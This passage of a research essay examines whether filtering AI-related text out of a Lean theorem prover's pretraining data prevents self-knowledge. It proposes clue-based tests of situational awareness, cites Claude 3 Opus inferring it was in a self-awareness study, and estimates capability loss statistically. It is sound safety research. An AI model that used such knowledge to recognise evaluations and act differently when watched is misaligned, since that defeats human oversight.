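A prover may know a fact because it read it or because it inferred it, and the choice of test questions can partly separate the two. Reasoning about mathematics can't reveal that OpenAI made ChatGPT, so a prover that knows this must have read it. But a prover might infer from Lean code alone that machines write some proofs. The experimenters should score questions about arbitrary facts separately from questions about inferable ones. If the prover fails the first kind and passes the second, the filter worked and the prover inferred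 some of what was missing.

Even the inferable questions measure only what the prover has already concluded, not what it could conclude with more time or a few more clues. For example, when Laine and colleagues used the older dataset to ask Claude 3 Opus to describe its situation, it inferred that it was part of a study of self-awareness in AI, although the prompt did not contain this information. But Claude 3 Opus already knew that it was an AI, and a filtered prover would have to infer that first.

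*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) treats better logical reasoning as a route to this sort of awareness, which is a worry for anyone building a theorem prover. It describes five levels of awareness. At the lowest, a system can identify itself as an AI; further up, it understands its own training; and at the highest, it can predict its own behaviour. Provers don't fit this order well. NanoProof's critic already predicts how long its own proofs will be, an ability that belongs near the top, but nothing suggests that the network can identify itself as an AI.

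The experimenters could give the prover clues and count how many it needs to work out that the writer of the proofs is a program. The first clue might be that something checks each proof within a second, the second that the writer never sleeps, and the third that thousands of copies of the writer exist. After each clue, they would compare the probabilities the prover gives to "program" and "person" as endings for a sentence about the writer. They would run the same test on the unfiltered twin and include irrelevant clues as a control.

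This would be a limited test for NanoProof, which cannot reason in words between the clue and the answer. A prover that writes out its reasoning could combine several clues, and the experimenters could read how it did so. If it can work out what it is from one or two clues, a carelessly worded prompt would probably give it enough information to do the same. The experimenters should also search the reasoning traces from its ordinary proofs, where it is given no clues, for remarks about what it is.

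## How much proving ability would be lost, and how to measure it

A filtered prover could score lower than its unfiltered counterpart for three reasons. It may have trained on less text. The filter may have removed useful mathematics and code along with the text about AI. Or the prover may lack self-knowledge that would have helped it find proofs. The experiment is meant to measure only the loss from missing self-knowledge, so the experimenters have to eliminate the other losses or measure them separately.

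### Training on less text

At NanoProof's scale, this loss can be zero. NanoProof pretrains on the first 10 billion of the 52 billion tokens in its source collection, so a filter could delete 80% of the collection and still leave enough. The experimenters should shuffle the documents first, because the files may be sorted by date or website, in which case the later documents would be a poor substitute for the deleted ones.

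A larger run may already use all the suitable text there is. A scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs, gives an idea of what it would lose. The best known is the "Chinchilla" law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. It predicts a model's average error per token, L, from its number of parameters, N, and its number of training tokens, D:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

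For a network of AlphaProof's size, with 3 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, the three terms are 1.69, 0.244 and 0.251, which add up to about 2.185. With 10% less text, the last term rises to 0.259. This increases the error by about 0.0075, or a third of one percent, which 10% more parameters would offset. The constants describe general text and would differ for mathematics, but the effect of a 10% cut should still be small.

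Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, provide a way to connect prediction error to the number of problems solved. They gave models of the Qwen2.5 design either the full 18 trillion tokens of pretraining, 10 billion tokens of general web text, or no pretraining, then trained every model on the same 3.2 million mathematics questions with worked answers. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems with short answers, the 7-billion-parameter models scored 93.6%, 88.0% and 79.5% respectively.

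Increasing the text from 10 billion tokens to 18 trillion, a factor of 1,800, raised the score by 5.6 points, or about 1.7 for each tenfold increase. If every tenfold increase adds the same amount, removing 10% of the text would lower the score by less than 0.1 points. The same calculation for the 1.5-billion-parameter models gives a loss of about 0.3 points. Either loss would be too small to detect.

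A prover like NanoProof probably depends more on its pretraining text than the models in that experiment did, so these figures may not apply well to it. Those models could learn most of their mathematics after pretraining, from about 100 billion tokens of practice, while NanoProof's next stage has only 258,000 proof steps. Hassid and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning, which they point out needs a model that can already produce some correct solutions.

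### Whether the cost grows with scale

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) conclude in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that, with enough compute, training on unfiltered data works best, which might suggest that filtering would weaken a prover. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. They then trained models of many sizes on each version and on the full sample, often for many passes. The smallest models did better on filtered text. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version, after enough passes.

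Larger models could even learn from documents whose words were in random order. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris".

But all five were quality filters, which remove things like spam, repetition and foreign languages, not topics. Each discarded roughly half of the text or more without replacing it, and the study mainly measured prediction error on general English. A narrow filter for a prover would remove a few percent of the text and replace it with other mathematics. So the study does not show that filtering out mentions of AI would make a prover worse.

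Mohri and colleagues' work does suggest when the loss from filtering might start to matter. For all 240 trillion tokens in their version of Common Crawl, they project that training on unfiltered text becomes better than training on filtered text at around 10³⁰ operations, about 40,000 times AlphaProof's total. With less text, this takes much less computation. A billion-parameter model did better on unfiltered text after roughly one pass through the 670-million-token sample, and after about ten passes through a 10-billion-token sample. A laboratory that trained a large prover repeatedly on all the good mathematical text in existence could reach this point too, because it would have nothing new to replace the deleted pages. Pages that mention AI, such as a forum thread about ChatGPT's algebra, might then be worth keeping.

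At a small scale, the filter might raise the score. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that the best share of web text to keep grows with the training budget, in proportion to compute to the power 0.14 for one collection and 0.25 for another. With a small budget, it is better to keep only text close to the task, and a page of number theory is closer to proving theorems than a page about AI companies. In the experiment, a small gain from the extra mathematics could hide a small loss from the prover's lack of knowledge about itself.

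### Losing useful mathematics and code

The mathematics that the narrow filter removes should matter little for competition problems. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on a further 100 billion tokens, changing only the mathematical web collection that supplied 30% of them. The model scored 40.6% on the MATH benchmark with the collection NanoProof uses, 4.8 and 6.6 points more than with two other collections. Since replacing the whole collection changed the score by only a few points, a filter that replaces a few percent of it should have much less effect, unless those pages are unusually important.

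The removed texts would be important for subjects close to machine learning, such as probability and optimisation, but results on MiniF2F's competition problems would hardly show the loss. The experimenters should therefore also test the provers on theorems from Mathlib and score each of these subjects separately.

The strict filter is harder to assess because it also removes code, and the evidence about code is mixed. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*. They pretrained models on a 10-trillion-token corpus with and without pure code (programs stripped of comments and explanations), replacing the code with more of every other kind of text to keep the total the same. The models trained with code scored 14.38% lower on mathematics on average. They scored 47% lower on OlympiadBench, a set of hard competition problems,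 but about the same on the school arithmetic of GSM8K.

Two smaller studies suggest the opposite. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) reports that, when sources of text were removed one at a time from the training of small models, a large code collection helped mathematics more than a mathematical collection helped code. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) compares small models that trained first on code or on web text and then received identical arithmetic training. The models that started with code solved 130 of 200 problems, and those that started with web text solved 26. This was a single artificial arithmetic task, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other tasks.

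I think these results are compatible. In *MathaMAGICal*, code replaced general web text. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the text that replaced code included additional mathematics. Code may be better preparation for mathematics than ordinary prose, but worse than mathematics itself. NanoProof's replacement text would be mathematical, so losing its code snippets might reduce its proving ability only a little.

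In both versions of the corpus, Zhao and colleagues also kept pages that mix code with explanation. They credit these pages with much of the benefit that earlier studies attributed to code. A strict filter would remove many of them.

Another of their experiments shows how the strict filter could do real damage. They trained a classifier to tell code from other text and ran it on their mathematics. It picked out documents laid out rather like programs, with explicit subgoals, separate cases and indented steps. When these documents replaced part of the ordinary mathematics, scores rose by 17.56% on average and by 48% on OlympiadBench, but fell by 6% on GSM8K. A filter that recognised code by its layout would delete this material, so anyone building a strict filter should check what it does to long, carefully structured proofs.

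None of these studies tested formal proofs. A Lean prover writes in a programming language, so it might gain more from training on code than a model that only has to produce a number. The nearest evidence is that Kripner and Straka saw no improvement from adding Lean code from GitHub, but their prover could already learn the language from Mathlib.

### Proving when the names mean nothing

A strict filter might also involve renaming parts of Lean that hint at computers, and perhaps other things, which could hurt a prover that relies on familiar names. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, tested this with the Natural Number Game, in which players prove facts about whole numbers from a few axioms. Li randomly replaced characters in the names of the game's definitions, operators, axioms and theorems. A theorem about addition might then refer to meaningless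 strings instead of `add` and `succ`, but its logical structure would be the same.

Five models each tried 68 problems five times at each of six levels of scrambling, from none to complete. The prompt contained the scrambled axioms, the earlier theorems and the permitted tactics.

| Model | Type | Change in accuracy across levels | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General | Significant drop | 0.024 |
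| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | Significant drop | 0.0001 |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning | Not significant | 0.086 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | Not significant | 0.157 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Specialised prover that also reasons | Not significant | 0.308 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing differences at least as large as those observed if scrambling had no effect. Li concludes that the reasoning models kept their accuracy. This is plausible, but GPT-5's result is close to the usual cut-off of 0.05, and a test with so few problems could easily miss a modest drop.

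All five models also took significantly longer to answer. They could take the extra time, but NanoProof has a fixed search budget, so anything that makes its search less efficient would reduce the number of proofs it finds. Kripner and Straka already rename hypotheses at random during training, which should make their prover less dependent on names than a model that wasn't trained on scrambled names.

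The experiment weakens one objection to filtering, that a prover needs the everyday meanings of words to follow a formal argument. It doesn't test the effect of removing self-knowledge, because all five models had presumably read plenty about AI, and scrambling the names of theorems didn't remove what they had learned.

### A forecast

The ranges below are my judgement, not the output of any model. For each one, I estimated the difference in MiniF2F score between a prover trained on filtered text and an otherwise identical prover trained on unfiltered text, averaged over many training runs. I assumed that deleted text is replaced where possible. I think there is an 80% chance that each difference falls within its range.

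| Prover | Filter | Most likely change | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoProof | Narrow | None | 1.5 points lower to 1 higher |
| NanoProof | Strict | 1.5 points lower | 5 lower to 1 higher |
| 3 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | Narrow | 0.5 points lower | 2 lower to 0.5 higher |
| 3 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | Strict | 4 points lower | 12 lower to 1 higher |

I expect almost no loss from the narrow filter because the removed tokens can be replaced, the removed mathematics is mostly irrelevant to competition problems, and facts about AI are of little help in writing one short tactic at a time. The earlier filtering studies also found small losses outside the subject they removed. If the narrowly filtered NanoProof scored five points lower in a first run, I would look for a mistake in the filter before attributing the gap to the prover's lack of knowledge about itself.

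The range for the strict filter is wide mainly because the evidence about code conflicts. The larger prover could lose more ability, since a corpus like AlphaProof's contains a lot of code as well as mathematics, and the filter would delete all of that code. But talkie, the model that Levine and colleagues trained on text from before 1931, was about as good with numbers as its counterpart trained on modern text, which offers some reassurance about arithmetic, though not about Lean.

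I think very little of any loss would come from missing self-knowledge, even under the strict filter. I am less confident about provers that reason at length in words, because none of this evidence comes from a filtered prover of that kind.

### A control that loses mathematics but not AI

Comparing a filtered prover with its unfiltered twin gives only the total loss. To separate the effect of losing mathematics from the effect of losing text about AI, the experimenters need a third prover as a control. Its corpus should lack a similar amount of similar mathematics but keep the text about AI.

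Researchers could build the control's corpus by matching documents. For each page that the filter removes, a program would find an unflagged page on the same branch of mathematics, with about the same length, date and quality score, and remove that page from the control's corpus instead. If the filter removes a lesson on training neural networks by gradient descent, the control might lose a lesson on finding a function's minimum by Newton's method. If the filter deletes only a sentence, such as an acknowledgement of Claude, the control would lose an equally dispensable sentence from another page. The researchers would then top up all three corpora to 10 billion tokens from the same reserve.

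The scores here are invented.

| Prover | What its corpus has lost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered twin | Nothing | 51.0% |
| Control | Similar mathematics with no mention of AI | 49.5% |
| Filtered prover | Text about AI and the mathematics mixed in with it | 49.0% |

In this example, 1.5 of the 2 lost points come from losing mathematics. Missing self-knowledge could explain at most the remaining 0.5, assuming the matching was good. It might explain less, since text about AI could also teach general reasoning.

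Other researchers have used parts of this design. *MathaMAGICal* compares removing each kind of training example with removing random examples. Removing worked examples reduced the score to zero out of 200, while removing code traces did no more harm than random removal. The random baseline makes it possible to tell whether a lower score came from the kind of example removed or simply from having fewer examples. *Nothing from Something* (2026) tests whether a language model that has never seen zero can work out how to use it. It compares models pretrained on filtered text, on "unfiltered, truncated" text and on no text. Truncating the unfiltered text presumably prevents its extra length from giving that model an advantage.

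Matching will fail where the filter removes nearly everything on a subject. For example, pages on the theory of neural networks have no close substitutes that never mention neural networks. For such pages, the control's training text could omit the mathematics and keep the prose about AI. If a page states a theorem about neural networks and then discusses the companies that use them, the filtered prover would lose the whole page and the control would lose only the theorem. Both provers would then train on exactly the same mathematics, which is a better match than any substitute page could provide. This works only where someone can separate the theorem from the discussion, and it leaves some disjointed pages in the control's training text.

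### How large a difference the tests can detect

MiniF2F's test half has 244 problems. If a prover solves a proportion p of n problems, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 3.2 percentage points for a score near 50% on 244 problems. The standard error of the difference between two such independent scores is √2 times as large, or 4.5 points. A difference is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error, so two provers tested on separate sets of problems would have to differ by about 9 points.

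The comparison is much more precise because the twins attempt the same problems. Only problems that one prover solves and the other fails give information about which is better. If the provers disagree on a proportion d of the n problems, the standard error of the difference in their solve rates is approximately √(d/n). With disagreement on 15% of 244 problems, or about 37, the standard error is 2.5 points, so a difference of about 5 points, or two standard errors, is enough to tell the provers apart. For example, one prover could solve 25 of those 37 problems and the other 12.

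An experiment would miss a true difference of exactly 5 points about half the time, because chance would push the measured difference below the significance threshold. The true difference would have to be about 7 points for an 80% chance of detection. I forecast a far smaller difference for NanoProof under the narrow filter, so an experiment that relied on MiniF2F alone would very probably find no significant difference, whether or not a real one existed.

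Reporting such a result as "no loss" would be a mistake. To claim that the filtered prover is about as strong, the experimenters should choose a margin in advance, such as 3 points, and show that the whole 95% confidence interval for the loss lies within it. Even if the twins scored the same on MiniF2F, the interval would run from 5 points worse to 5 points better, which is too wide for a 3-point margin. With the same 15% disagreement, an interval with half-width w, written as a proportion, requires 0.15 × (1.96/w)² problems.

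| Half-width of the 95% interval | Problems needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 230 |
| 3 points | 640 |
| 2 points | 1,440 |
| 1 point | 5,760 |

The easiest source of more problems is the 96,967 statements that NanoProof uses for reinforcement learning. The experimenters could set aside 1,500 of them, after removing near-duplicates, and keep them out of every prover's training. Some machine-translated statements may be false or trivial, but these would only make the test less sensitive, because both provers would fail the false ones and solve the trivial ones. Ideally, the experimenters would choose statements that an earlier version of NanoProof solved sometimes but not always.

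Rewritten problems are a second source of test problems. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (Olejniczak, Dimitrov et al., 2026) makes between 5 and 15 versions of each of the 488 MiniF2F problems, about 5,700 statements, and confirms in Lean that the versions are equivalent. A prover that can solve one version can often solve the others, so the statements provide less information than 5,700 independent problems would. If each problem has m versions and results on them have a correlation of r, the effective number of problems is about the number of statements divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. If r is 0.5, the 5,700 statements are equivalent to about 900 independent problems.

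Averaging scores over several versions of each problem also makes it less likely that an effect of wording will be mistaken for a loss of proving ability. With eight attempts per problem, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 78.4% of the original validation problems but 71.1% when Olejniczak and colleagues gave it one random rewrite of each. Some problems went from no successes in 64 attempts to 16 in 16. *MathAdv* (2026), a benchmark with problems rewritten by experts, shows the same tendency on a smaller number of cases. Since wording alone can shift a score by 7 points, a filtered prover might fall behind just because it had seen fewer problems phrased as they are in MiniF2F. NanoProof should be less sensitive to wording than DeepSeek-Prover-V2 because it works from the current proof state, not the text of the whole theorem, although a limited search budget brings back some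 of the sensitivity.

### Repeating the training

Two provers trained on the same text will differ somewhat because they start from different random weights and process the documents in a different order. Testing on more problems cannot correct for this variation. NanoProof's published repeats varied by only 0.4 points, but they shared a pretrained network, so that figure excludes variation from pretraining.

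Suppose the standard deviation between full repeats is 2 points. With one prover of each kind, luck in training alone could easily produce a difference of 5.5 points. The uncertainty falls to about 3 points with five of each, and to about 2 with ten. Combining ten repeats with 1,500 problems gives an interval of roughly 2.7 points either way, which is just narrow enough for a 3-point margin if the measured loss is close to zero. This interval slightly overstates the uncertainty, because some of the 15% disagreement is due to luck in training.

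The cost is still moderate. Ten filtered provers, ten twins and ten controls would cost about $17,400, at $580 for each NanoProof. Testing them all on 1,500 more problems would add about $16,000 with the full sixteen attempts per problem, or $4,000 with four. The experimenters could begin with three of each, measure how much the scores vary, and then decide how many more to train.

Prediction error is a more sensitive measure for the early stages and takes less compute. Kripner and Straka set aside 29,000 Mathlib proof steps, and the experimenters can compare how well each prover predicts the human tactics in those steps before running any reinforcement learning. A difference of 0.01 in prediction error is hard for most readers to interpret, but it can be converted into compute with a method from Rathi and Radford. The experimenters would train several unfiltered models with different amounts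 of compute, plot error against compute on logarithmic axes, and find the amount at which an unfiltered model matches the filtered one. If a filtered prover trained with 6 × 10¹⁹ operations did only as well as an unfiltered one trained with 5.4 × 10¹⁹, filtering would be equivalent to losing 10% of the compute.

A prover trained on filtered text could predict human tactics slightly worse and still find as many proofs, since Lean accepts any valid proof, not just the one a person wrote. So the conversion is useful for spotting damage early and comparing versions of the filter, but the final comparison should be based on the number of problems solved.
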